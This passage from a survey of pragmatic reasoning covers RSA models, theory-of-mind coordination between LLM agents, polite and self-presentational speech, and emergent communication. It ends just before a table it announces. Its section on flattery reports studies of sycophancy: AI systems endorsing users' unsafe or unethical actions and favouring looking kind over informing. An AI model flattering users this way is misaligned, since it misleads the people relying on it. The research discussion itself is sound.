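Two order-0 agents never score, because both switch to B and then both switch back. Two order-1 agents also fail, because each stays with A and waits for the other to switch. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed at once and keep succeeding. An order-0 agent and an order-2 agent fail despite their different depths, because the order-2 agent's longer reasoning leads it to the same action as the order-0 agent. A pair succeeds only if at least one agent correctly predicts the other.

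In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this game for 15 rounds with agents built on Meta's Llama 3.3 language model. To fix each agent's order, they had the model predict what a partner one order lower would do and then choose its own action. Pairs one order apart scored the maximum of 75 points, and all the others scored zero. Pairs one order apart again did better when two agents had to pass each other on a small grid, needing six to eight steps on average, while the others averaged between 23 and the limit of 30.

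Mu and colleagues then built an agent that works out its partner's order during play. It keeps three models of its partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and checks which best predicts what the partner does. One version always uses the model with the fewest mistakes so far. It scored 75 against partners of orders 0 and 2 and lost only one round against order 1, but it scored zero against a copy of itself. The copies see the same history and follow the same rule, so they always switch models at the same time. Another version chooses a model at random, giving more weight to those with fewer mistakes. Two copies of this version can choose differently, and they averaged about 68 points.

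Matching reasoning depths matters less when many actions would work. Mu and colleagues added a third option, so that two of the three choices would differ from the partner's, and made the model's outputs more random. Most mismatched pairs then scored between 50 and 66, though one pair whose depths differed by one order scored only 46.5. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear which mattered more.

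### Speakers who assume too much

A speaker who assumes the listener reasons pragmatically can be brief. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, measured what happens when the listener reasons less than the speaker assumes. The listener, a neural network, had to pick one image out of five from a description of its colour, its shape or both. The speaker was either S1, which models a literal listener, or S2, which models a pragmatic one (these are the labels used above, which differ from the paper's). On average, S1 used 1.24 words and S2 used 1.09.

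When Naszádi and colleagues tested a network that had already learned the words, the simpler speaker, S1, was better for both kinds of listener, although they had expected matching levels to work best. The literal listener chose correctly 85.5% of the time with S1 and 80.5% with S2. Pragmatic reasoning raised the network's score with S2 only to 81.2% and made almost no difference with S1. The network had not learned the words perfectly, so it still benefited from receiving more of them.

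Pragmatic reasoning helped more while the network was still learning. When S1 taught, networks that reasoned pragmatically reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for those that took words literally. Both did slightly worse when S2 taught. But accuracy doesn't measure brevity, and S2 used about 12% fewer words, so a speaker who cares about brevity might accept the extra mistakes.

### When the speaker is four years old

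People also adjust to how deeply they think a speaker reasons. In Mayn, Loy and Demberg's *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), participants saw three objects and a message, and divided 100 points among the objects according to which one they thought the speaker meant. In the critical trials, the message was "red" and two of the objects were a red square and a red triangle. The speaker could send "triangle" but not "square". A speaker who meant the triangle could have said so, which suggests that "red" means the square. Some participants believed the messages came from another adult, and others believed they came from a four-year-old.

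Participants gave the square 70.8 points on average when the speaker was an adult and 57.3 when the speaker was a child. But the children in the cover story were sending messages to an alien, so participants might have been making allowances for the alien rather than the child. Mayn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 160 new participants, replacing the alien with a photograph of a child. The gap shrank, with 70.7 points for the adult and 62.2 for the child. When the objects left no ambiguity, participants trusted the child as much as the adult, so they were not simply assuming that children choose messages at random.

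Mayn and colleagues model this by adding to RSA a weight, λ, for the listener's confidence that the speaker always picks the best message. The alternative is a speaker who picks any true message at random. Both would say "red" for the square, since they have no other true message. For the triangle, the careful speaker never says "red" and the random one says it half the time. If both red objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the square is

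$$P(\text{square} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-\lambda)/2} = \frac{2}{3-\lambda}$$

This rises from 0.67, when the listener is sure that the speaker picks at random, to 1, when he is sure that she picks the best message. The average for the child was below 0.67, so beliefs about the speaker cannot be the whole explanation. Many participants split their points evenly between the two red objects, as a literal listener would, and more did so for the child. Mayn and colleagues think that hearing from a child probably made some people reason less deeply themselves. But even among participants who explained the inference correctly, the square received 85 points when the speaker was an adult and 76 when it was a child. One participant wrote that they did not know how good children are at "thinking logically like that".

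This is good evidence that interpretation depends on how the listener thinks the speaker reasons, although people may need prompting to take this into account. Mayn and colleagues found no clear effect in a version that mentioned the child's age but included neither the alien nor a photograph.

### When partners can stop modelling each other

Drivers rarely think about what oncoming drivers believe, because everyone already knows which side to drive on. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2024), in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, simulated how two agents might come to rely on shared knowledge in this way. The agents played a cooperative card game in which they took turns adding cards to piles that count up or down, without showing their hands or talking. An agent that played too many cards at once could make its partner's cards unplayable, but one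 that held back risked losing the chance to play its own. Each agent watched how eagerly its partner played and adjusted its own play accordingly. When it noticed that its partner's behaviour and the score had stopped changing, it assumed common ground and stopped adjusting.

Pairs that reached this point together kept playing 87 to 90 of the 98 cards. If only one agent had really settled, the pair's play slowly became more selfish and its scores fell. The same decline happened quickly if both were mistaken about having settled. Neither agent could recover without modelling its partner again. "Common ground" overstates what two agents share when they have stopped noticing changes, but the simulation does show how earlier modelling can leave a habit that makes further modelling unnecessary.

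Planning for a shared goal can reduce the need for deeper reasoning. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a speaker and listener trying to reach one of several objects on a grid. Only the speaker knew which one. She could walk to it herself or name its colour or shape, and both shared the reward and the penalty for every step. A listener who plans for the pair can rule out objects that the speaker could easily have reached herself. With six objects, the simplest pair that planned this way earned 78% of the best possible score in one layout and 64% in another. The deepest RSA pair, whose listener did not use this clue, earned 50% and 45%. More levels usually helped both kinds of pair, but the worst combination in every case was a level-2 speaker with a level-0 listener.

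The shortcut depends on knowing what the partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), language models had to coordinate on the same choice and did best when both sides had the same information. When one side knew something the other did not, most models matched correctly only 20–30% of the time, although one came close to 100%. Prompting the models to reason explicitly about each other worked only for the most capable ones.

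### Choosing a depth

The best depth of reasoning depends first on the partner. If a listener reasons at order 1, the speaker should reason at order 2, because a speaker who goes further overestimates the listener. A speaker who doesn't know the listener's depth can be more explicit, which helped both literal and pragmatic listeners in Naszádi and colleagues' experiments.

The number of levels worth having also depends on ambiguity. In the earlier example of the spheres and cone, "cone" identifies its object at every level, so further reasoning gains nothing. People may save their reasoning for harder cases. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimated depth from nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person described a colour so that another could pick it out of three. The fitted model included pragmatic speakers only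 when the colours were hardest to tell apart. It treated speakers in the least successful pairs as purely literal and those in more successful pairs as a mixture of literal and pragmatic. But this is weak evidence about what people were thinking, because a purely literal model predicted the right colour almost as well. Estimates of depth also depend on the model. On the human data that Zaslavsky and colleagues used, the best depth was 1 for standard RSA and 5 for their variant.

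Finally, another level has to justify the extra computation it requires. An RSA speaker compares every message she could send, which is easy with a dozen words but impossible with all the sentences of English. Considering only a few likely candidates can reduce the computation, and Yuan and colleagues found that it even improved accuracy when both sides did it, because they settled sooner on separate words for separate objects. Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, argue that clearing up misunderstandings as they arise can also replace some of the reasoning. A listener who hears "blue" and cannot tell which object the speaker means can ask "Which one?", though this makes the conversation longer.

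## How does a speaker choose words to shape what the listener thinks of it?

The speakers in the last two sections mostly wanted a listener to find an object, a tile or a door. People also consider their own reputation when they choose words. To see how this can change what they say, suppose that half of all work is good and half of all reviewers are honest. Honest reviewers call good work "good" and bad work "bad". The other half are kind and call everything "good".

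| | Good work | Bad work |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest reviewer** | "good" | "bad" |
| **Kind reviewer** | "good" | "good" |

The reviewer says "good" in three of the four equally likely cases and is honest in only one of those three, so a listener who hears "good" thinks the reviewer is honest with probability 1/3. Only an honest reviewer says "bad", so a listener who hears "bad" is certain the reviewer is honest. A reviewer who wants to seem honest therefore has a reason to call good work "bad".

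Calling things "bad" to look honest works only on listeners who don't expect it. Suppose a third group of reviewers, as large as each of the others, calls everything "bad" for this reason. Three of the six cases now produce "bad", and the reviewer is honest in only one of them, so harsh words are no better evidence of honesty than praise.

### Three goals in one remark

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added this concern for reputation to the RSA model. In their main example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann privately gives it a rating, *s*, of between zero and three hearts. She then chooses a remark, *u*, by weighing three goals and subtracting the cost of saying it:

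$$U(u;s) = \omega_{inf}\log P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{soc}\,E_{P_{L_1}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{pres}\log P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u) - C(u)$$

The three ω's are weights that add up to 1. The informational utility, weighted by ω<sub>inf</sub>, increases with the probability Bob gives to Ann's true rating. The social utility, weighted by ω<sub>soc</sub>, is the average value to Bob of the ratings he thinks possible. Yoon and colleagues set that value equal to the number of hearts, so any remark that makes Bob think well of his poem raises this term, whether or not the poem deserves it.

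The last goal is self-presentational utility, the value Ann places on Bob believing certain things about her. In this model, those beliefs concern her motives, which the number φ summarises. She aims for φ = 1 if she wants Bob to think she cares only about informing him, and φ = 0 if she wants him to think she cares only about being kind.

For a reviewer who wants to seem honest, "good" has a self-presentational utility of log(1/3), or −1.10, and "bad" has a self-presentational utility of log 1, or zero. But calling good work "bad" has an informational utility of minus infinity, because the listener would rule out the truth, so a reviewer who gave any weight to informing the listener would never do it. In Yoon and colleagues' model, each word fits each rating to some degree, so Ann can give up a little accuracy for a better image.

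Bob has to work out the rating and Ann's motives together:

$$P_{L_1}(s,\phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s,\phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

He imagines a simpler speaker, S1, who wants to inform and please a literal listener and does not think about her own image:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s,\phi) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\phi\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,E_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] - C(u)]\big)$$

If Ann says the poem was amazing, Bob can't tell whether it was or whether she is being nice. If she says it was terrible, it probably was, and she is probably not trying to be nice. Ann foresees these conclusions, which makes her a second-order speaker in the model's terms, whereas the first-order speaker, S1, thinks only about a literal listener. A listener who also asked what image Ann was trying to project would need another level of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues suspect that people reserve such reasoning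 for "very special relationships".

### Why "it wasn't terrible" seems both kind and honest

A reduced version of the model shows how an indirect remark can affect a speaker's image. Suppose work is either bad, worth 0 to the listener, or good, worth 3. The speaker can say that it was terrible, that it wasn't terrible, or that it was amazing. S1 may care only about informing (φ = 1), only about being kind (φ = 0), or equally about both (φ = 0.5). All the possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the cost term is zero for every remark, and α is 3. If the literal listener interprets the remarks as in the second column, the pragmatic listener reaches the conclusions in the other four.

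| Remark | Literal listener: work is good | Pragmatic listener: work is good | Speaker wants only to inform | Speaker wants both | Speaker wants only to be kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"terrible"** | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| **"wasn't terrible"** | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| **"amazing"** | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A speaker who wants only to inform says "wasn't terrible" of bad work 8% of the time, because "terrible" is more informative. A speaker who wants only to be kind says it 6% of the time, because "amazing" is more pleasing. But a speaker who wants to do both says it 54% of the time, so the listener takes the phrase as a sign that the speaker has both goals. In the full model, too, only a speaker who wants to look both kind and honest favours indirect remarks. One who wants to look kind praises extravagantly, and one who wants to look honest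 is blunter than an honest speaker would be. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a group whose members all want to look honest could become more and more critical.

"Wasn't terrible" also conveys bad news better than its literal meaning suggests. The literal listener puts the probability that the work is good at 0.60, but the pragmatic listener allows for the speaker's tact and lowers it to 0.38.

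### Testing the model on people

Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say. Each read 12 scenes, one for every combination of the four ratings and three goals (to be informative, to be kind, or both). Participants built each remark by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another. The instructions did not mention Ann's image. When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both kind and informative, participants chose "wasn't" more often than when she had only one of those goals.

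The researchers then used Bayes factors to compare the full model with versions that left out one or two goals. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, and it penalises unnecessary flexibility.

| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, be kind, present oneself | 0.97 | |
| Inform, present oneself | 0.96 | −11.1 |
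| Inform, be kind | 0.92 | −25.1 |
| Inform | 0.83 | −274.9 |

Models without the informational goal explained less than a quarter of the variance. The full model did at least 50,000 times better than the next best model, and only it reproduced people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when Ann had both goals and the work deserved no hearts.

The fitted weights are more surprising.

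| Ann's goal | ω<sub>inf</sub> | ω<sub>soc</sub> | ω<sub>pres</sub> | φ she projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row. But these numbers depend on which other terms are in the model, so they don't directly measure how much people care about their image. Without the kindness term, the φ for a kind speaker falls from 0.37 to 0.04, presumably because remarks that were explained by kindness now have to be explained by wanting to seem kind.

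The comparison also left out rival explanations. Carcassi and Franke's *How to handle the truth* (2023) derives indirect speech from just two goals, being kind and being sufficiently truthful and informative, plus a strategic choice of what content to convey. Gotzner and Scontras's *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* (2024) argues that negation gives the speaker deniability, since someone who says "not happy" to mean "sad" can retreat to the literal meaning if challenged. Yoon and colleagues reply that deniability matters most when interests conflict, but that people are polite to their friends too. Each side may be right about different conversations. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* notes that earlier experiments on negated adjectives fit the loophole theory and two of its competitors equally well.

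Negation is also rare when people choose their own words. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, let people and language models write their own replies to the same scenes. Of 1,248 replies, 527 used the kind of evaluation that Yoon and colleagues had offered, and only 35 of those used negation. People have other ways to be tactful, such as "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb."

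### When a good impression is not worth the trouble

If a listener is already 95% sure that a reviewer is honest, hearing "good" lowers this only to about 90%, so the reviewer has little to gain from being harsh. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, tested a similar idea with actions instead of words. In simplified notation, the utility of an action *a* in their model is

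$$U(a) = w_{self}R_{self}(a) + w_{other}R_{other}(a) - w_{pres}\,D_{KL}\big[p(b \mid a)\,\|\,\rho(b)\big]$$

The two *R* terms are the rewards to the person acting and to the other person. The last term is a penalty for making the wrong impression. Here *b* is how much the person acting cares about the other, *p* is what the other will believe about *b* after seeing the action, and ρ is what the person acting would like the other to believe. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far apart the distributions *p* and ρ are, and is zero when they match.

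In the experiment, 99 people played a traveller on the way to a work meeting. A computer-controlled character asked them to deliver something to a friend, and they chose one of four routes.

| Route | Delivers the item? | What the character learns | Arrival at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | It was delivered | Very late |
| **B** | Yes | Nothing | Late |
| **C** | No | Nothing | Slightly late |
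| **D** | No | It was not delivered | On time |

A and B both deliver the item, but B is quicker, so someone who cared about the delivery but not about appearances would choose B. Likewise, someone would have a reason to choose C over D only if they cared about appearances.

Participants delivered the item about 50% of the time when the character already trusted them, but 77% when trust was low and 79% when it was moderate. They also delivered more often for characters whose opinions changed easily (79%) than for those whose opinions never changed (63%). They started work earlier when the character was away and could not see them. The full model explained 62% of the variance in their choices, compared with 25% without the presentational term.

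The averages combine two kinds of participant. The model explained 76% of the variance in one half of the group but only 22% in the other half, who were more sensitive to whether the character could change its mind. The character's face also showed how much it trusted the participant, and Btesh and colleagues point out that a person can look displeased with someone they trust. So some participants may have been trying to cheer the character up, or have learned during practice which route suited which face.

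### What a round number suggests about the speaker

A speaker can shape a listener's impression of her only if she knows what impressions different words create. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) tested whether language models make the same inferences as people from precise and approximate numbers. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and he tells an insurance agent that it cost "$500" or "about $500". In another version, he answers a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle.

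In an earlier experiment, 371 people rated speakers like Jamie on six traits. The precise speakers seemed more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. Precision helped a speaker's image more when the context called for it, as with the insurance agent. The human data contained ten statistically significant effects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each got the direction of all ten right.

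The models were less accurate about the strength of the effects. On average, GPT-4o mini's effects differed from the human ones by 39% of the human effect's size, Claude's by 54% and Gemini's by 148%. Mühlenbernd then asked the models to consider what the speaker might know and why he might have chosen those words. This reduced the error to 31% for Claude and 85% for Gemini, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini. A prompt about alternative wordings increased Gemini's error to 209%, but it also included a worked example with a high rating, which may have influenced the answers.

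These models had therefore learned the direction in which word choice shifts an impression, though some would overestimate the size of the shift. But the test asked them to judge Jamie, not to predict what a listener would think of them.

### An agent that listens to itself

Programmers can also build an imagined listener into a machine. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, did this to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. They gave each chatbot a persona, such as "I am a blonde girl with short hair", but even the best chatbots of the time often failed to follow it. In one example, a chatbot gave "brown" a much higher probability in a reply that contradicted this persona than it gave "blonde" in the correct reply.

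The new agent builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing a token, it calculates how well an imagined listener could pick out its persona from a set of three. In simplified notation, with *i* for the persona, *u<sub>t</sub>* for the next token and *p<sub>t</sub>* for the listener's belief so far,

$$L_0(i \mid u_t) \propto S_0(u_t \mid i)^{\beta}\,p_t(i)$$

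$$S_1(u_t \mid i) \propto L_0(i \mid u_t)^{\alpha}\,S_0(u_t \mid i)$$

S0 is the original chatbot. The listener estimates how likely S0 would be to produce the token under each persona, and β controls how much the newest token counts. S1 then raises the score of tokens that indicate the right persona. The listener's belief carries over to the next token, so evidence builds up through the sentence. This version of RSA starts from a speaker instead of a literal listener.

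For example, suppose S0 gives "brown" a probability of 10% and "blonde" 2% when it has the blonde persona, but gives "brown" 10% and "blonde" 0.5% when it has either of the other personas. If β is 1 and the listener initially considers the three personas equally likely, "brown" leaves the probability of the blonde persona at 1/3, while "blonde" raises it to 2/3. When α is 1, this doubles the score of "blonde" relative to "brown", but "brown" still scores higher because S0 favors it five to one. When α is 3, the relative score of "blonde" increases eightfold instead, so "blonde" scores higher.

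Kim and colleagues tested the method on three chatbots and 542 dialogues, each with 31 possible replies to rank. The original chatbots ranked a contradictory reply first 42–47% of the time. Adding an imagined listener, with two alternative personas selected by a trained memory network, reduced this to 20–25%. For one chatbot, it also raised human judges' average consistency score from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the judges found the replies about as engaging as before.

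A separate program trained to detect contradictions worked better than the imagined listener, cutting the contradiction rate to 6–10%, but it needed labelled examples. Combining the two methods worked slightly better still. Giving the persona too much weight also made the language less coherent. With α at 10, a chatbot whose persona liked cats and building houses wrote that "construction workers earn 5 cats".

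Kim and colleagues call their agent "self-conscious", but only in the psychological sense of being concerned with how others see it. Even that description is generous, since the agent's imagined listener is computed by inverting the chatbot's own probabilities. The listener model has no information about the actual person, such as whether they have already seen a photograph of the speaker or care about hair. But the agent certainly uses this model to choose its words, because its designers built it in.

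### Fitting the polite-speech model to language models

Most language models were not explicitly programmed to imagine a listener, so researchers have to look for signs that they do. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave such models Yoon and colleagues' scenes, with ratings from one to five stars, and asked them to choose among the eight remarks. They also asked the models separately whether each remark was true of each rating. From the answers, they estimated the weights and the φ that best explained each model's choices.

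Murthy and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Some prompts stated no goal, while others told the model to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Murthy and colleagues compared the models with the people in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, whose weights appear in the table above. The comparison is rough because the rating scales differed and Murthy and colleagues left out the penalty for longer remarks.

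The prompts generally moved the models in the expected direction, but further than they moved people. Telling a model to be informative raised its informational weight and its φ sharply. Telling it to make the listener feel good lowered both and raised the weight on self-presentation. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* reports a similar difference between models and people in another experiment. People using an artificial language favoured the form that brought them more success but drifted towards forms they had recently seen others use, whereas language models relied almost entirely on their instructions.

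When the prompt stated no goal, even a small reasoning budget (a limit on how much text a model can use to work through a question before answering) raised φ by about 0.23, so the models seemed to put more emphasis on looking informative. A medium budget had about the same effect. Claude and OpenAI's models also gave more weight to informing the listener when they reasoned, but Gemini showed no significant change in any of the three weights.

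Murthy and colleagues further trained two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that people or other AI systems had preferred. They used two sets of preferences and two training methods, and measured the weights repeatedly during training.

- Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.
- The dataset that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions produced a higher informational weight. The one that emphasised being helpful and harmless produced a higher social weight.
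- The starting model mattered more than either the dataset or the method. Qwen gave more weight to informing and less to self-presentation than Llama did, and training did not close the gap.

The small difference between methods may not hold elsewhere. Each run went through the data only once, and one method used a scoring model already trained on parts of both datasets.

### The link to flattery

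Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with a user's beliefs ahead of the truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a broader definition that includes excessive support for the image users want to have of themselves. It also cites research showing that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

Murthy and colleagues proposed that a sycophantic speaker would put a lot of weight on looking kind, but little on informing the listener or on the listener's feelings. All the models showed this pattern when prompted to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, and the change was sharpest with a small reasoning budget.

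This is suggestive, but the researchers had effectively asked for flattery, and they did not check the pattern against a separate measure of sycophancy. It is also hard to tell from the remarks alone whether a speaker wants to be kind or to seem kind. In the reduced model above, "amazing" is the best choice for both goals. Testing the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, as Murthy and colleagues suggest, would be a better check.

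Real listeners may not recognize flattery as well as the model's listener does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. One reason may be that people are less likely to doubt a speaker's honesty when they already agree with the praise. In the reviewer example, a listener who is already 90% sure that his work is good lowers his estimate of the reviewer's honesty only from 0.50 to 0.47 when he hears "good".

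### Does a good fit reveal a listener model?

The fitted weights give some support to the view that a language model represents a listener and cares what the listener thinks of it. They predicted answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back, and they changed in sensible ways with the instructions. Zhao also found that large models, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when they had both goals and the work deserved no hearts.

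But in the main text, Murthy and colleagues compare the fitted model only with the same model using random settings. The average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted settings and 0.06 with the random ones. This shows that the settings matter, but not that the model needs a self-presentational term. A comparison like the one Yoon and colleagues made for people, which removed one goal at a time, could test whether it does.

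A more basic problem is that the researchers put the listener in the equations. The scenes vary the rating and the speaker's goal, but never what the listener already believes about the speaker. A program that had learned from its training text which remarks go with which ratings and goals could give the same answers without representing a listener. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) shows that similar behaviour can conceal differences in a model's internal activity. It compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

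Zhao's results also show that models can match people on average but differ in detail. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at about 0.75, but even the best models usually gave the same answer every time where people's answers varied. When writing freely, the models hedged even their praise, while people became warmer. A listener who expects human habits might take "your analysis seems reasonably sound" as a criticism. A speaker with an accurate model of the listener should foresee this. It may not matter much in practice, since human judges preferred the models' replies to people's 66% of the time.

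A stronger test would keep the poem and the instructions the same and change only the listener's opinion of the speaker, as Btesh and colleagues did with their delivery game. If a model became blunter with a listener who already thought it kind, and gentler with one who thought it cold, the self-presentational term could explain a difference that the rating and the instructions could not.

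## Do agents that invent their own language come to model their listeners?

A language model may use "it wasn't terrible" instead of "it was bad" only because people do. Researchers can rule out this explanation by studying artificial agents that start with no language and develop signals as they learn to solve a task together. This field is called emergent communication. Its standard experiment, the referential game, adapts Lewis's signalling game to train neural networks.

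Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, used a typical version of the game, in which only the speaker knows which of two coloured objects is the target. The speaker sends a message of up to five symbols from an alphabet of 17, and the listener picks an object. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 if not. The messages and choices are random at first, but after each success a learning rule makes the speaker more likely to send that message for that object, and the listener more likely to pick that object when it receives the message. After a million training games, the listener chose correctly 90.1% of the time with new objects. The agents had invented a code that mainly described colours, in which *okccc* stood for most yellow and white objects.

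### Success without a listener model

*Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) describes two signs that agents are communicating. One is positive signalling, where the speaker's messages correlate with what it sees. The other is positive listening, where the listener's actions correlate with the messages it receives. In the paper's game, the speaker sees a whole map, while the listener sees only the squares around it and has time to explore one of two paths. A flag is placed at random on one of the paths, so the pair can find it more than half the time only by communicating. If the speaker always sends 1 for left and 2 for right, but the listener always goes left, there is positive signalling without positive listening.

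Researchers can measure positive listening by changing the message while keeping the scene the same, and calculating the mutual information between the message *m* and the action *a*:

$$I(m;a)=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a)\log_2\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

The measure is zero if the message makes no difference to what the listener does. It is one bit if the two messages are equally common and the listener always follows them. But Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky point out that it can miss a listener that remembers a message and acts on it later.

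Agents can show both signs without modelling each other. In the flag game, the speaker needs only the rule "flag on the left, send 1" and the listener only the rule "on receiving 1, go left". Neither rule represents the other agent. The speaker that Kang and colleagues trained could not have chosen its words to rule out the wrong object, because its network received only the target as input.

Several groups therefore built listener models into their agents. The main experiments described here date from 2018 to 2021 and used small networks, but they are still useful because their designers specified exactly what each agent could represent.

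### Messages the speaker would understand itself

A speaker that cannot observe how its listener interprets messages can assume that the listener works as it does. This is the idea behind the obverter method, which Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, applied to a game with pictures. Each agent sees one object, in one of eight colours and five shapes, and the listener must decide from the speaker's message whether the two objects are of the same kind. An agent uses a single network for speaking and listening. Given a picture and a message, the network estimates the probability that they match. To describe a picture, the speaker

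1. tries adding each of five symbols to the message so far, and estimates how well each result matches the picture;
2. keeps the symbol that gives the highest estimate;
3. repeats these steps until the estimate passes 0.95 or the message reaches 20 symbols.

Only the listener learns from each game, by adjusting its network towards the right answer. The agents regularly swap roles, so an agent that has learned to understand its partner then uses the same network to speak to that partner.

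After 6,940 rounds of training, the listener was right 93% of the time, but the two agents were describing red spheres with entirely different strings of letters. By round 16,760, accuracy had reached 98% and the agents mostly used the same messages. The first part of a message usually indicated the shape and the second part the colour. For instance, a red box was *aaaac* or *aaaae*, and a red sphere was *aac* or *aae*.

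In a separate test that paired every kind of object with every kind, including its own, these agents scored 95.4%. A listener that always answered "different" would have scored 97.5%, because only 40 of the 1,600 pairings matched. The training figure is better evidence, since always giving that answer would have scored only about 75% there. Choi and colleagues also trained agents without five of the objects, then showed the speaker and listener the same new object. The listener recognised the match 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the object, with only ten trials for each. The researchers did not compare the method's accuracy with that of speakers trained without it, so the experiment shows that agents can learn this way but not how much the listener model helps.

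### Predicting what the student will believe

A speaker can also keep a separate model of its listener. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) calls the speaker a teacher and the listener a student. The teacher estimates how likely the student thinks each object is to be the target. Before sending a message, it predicts how every possible message would change those beliefs. It scores each message by how likely it is to lead the student to the target, minus a penalty for using that message, and favours those with higher scores.

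The two agents train in turns, with the teacher learning to predict a fixed student and the student then adapting to a fixed teacher. Yuan and colleagues also use the example of the blue sphere, red sphere and blue cone. If the words already have their usual meanings, the teacher first learns to send "cone" for the cone, and the student can then learn to take "blue" as the blue sphere. In the experiments, after one phase of training, pairs mastered targets that had a word that applied to no other object. In later phases, they improved on targets that needed the extra inference.

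Yuan and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, using sets of numbers and pictures of objects. The teacher could send only one message per game. The table shows the percentage of games each method won.

| What the speaker considers | 4 number sets | 4 pictures | 7 number sets | 7 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the target** | 79.1 | 86.9 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| **All the candidates** | 96.8 | 97.0 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
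| **All the candidates and the student's beliefs** | 98.9 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 97.4 |

The advantage was greatest with seven candidates, when a single word was less likely to identify the target. During training, the student reported its actual beliefs to the teacher after every message, which is much more informative than a reward of 0 or 1. The earlier speakers did not have this extra information, and some of the improvement may come from it. In testing, the teacher had to rely on its own predictions.

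Agents that start with a human vocabulary can evidently drift away from it and still understand each other, so high accuracy doesn't show that their messages have kept their original meanings. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught the agents an attribute for each message, such as a colour or a shape, before letting them play. With four candidates, the new method's teacher sent messages that were true of new targets 98.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the earlier method that considered all the candidates. Yet the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 98.6% and 97.0%.

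### Reasoning on one side or both

Kang and colleagues asked whether it is enough for the speaker to model the listener, or whether the listener must reason about the speaker too. They let their agents develop a code as described above, and added the reasoning only afterwards. They looked closely at about 200 games in which the two objects had the same or similar colours. In these games, the trained agents did little better than guessing.

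The one-sided speaker considers which messages would lead the listener to the target, and sends whichever of those it would be most likely to use anyway. The listener follows its habits. In two-sided reasoning, both agents start from their trained habits and work out how each would respond to the other. Kang and colleagues tried two-sided reasoning with RSA (α = 1) and with iterated best response, in which each side always makes its best choice.

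Another method uses game theory. Both agents look for pairs of strategies that would let them communicate about either object, and prefer those closest to their habits. If no pair is best for both agents, the speaker can still use a message that stands for the same object in every equilibrium.

The last column of the table gives the results when each agent had to learn its model of the other instead of receiving an exact copy. All figures are percentages of games won.

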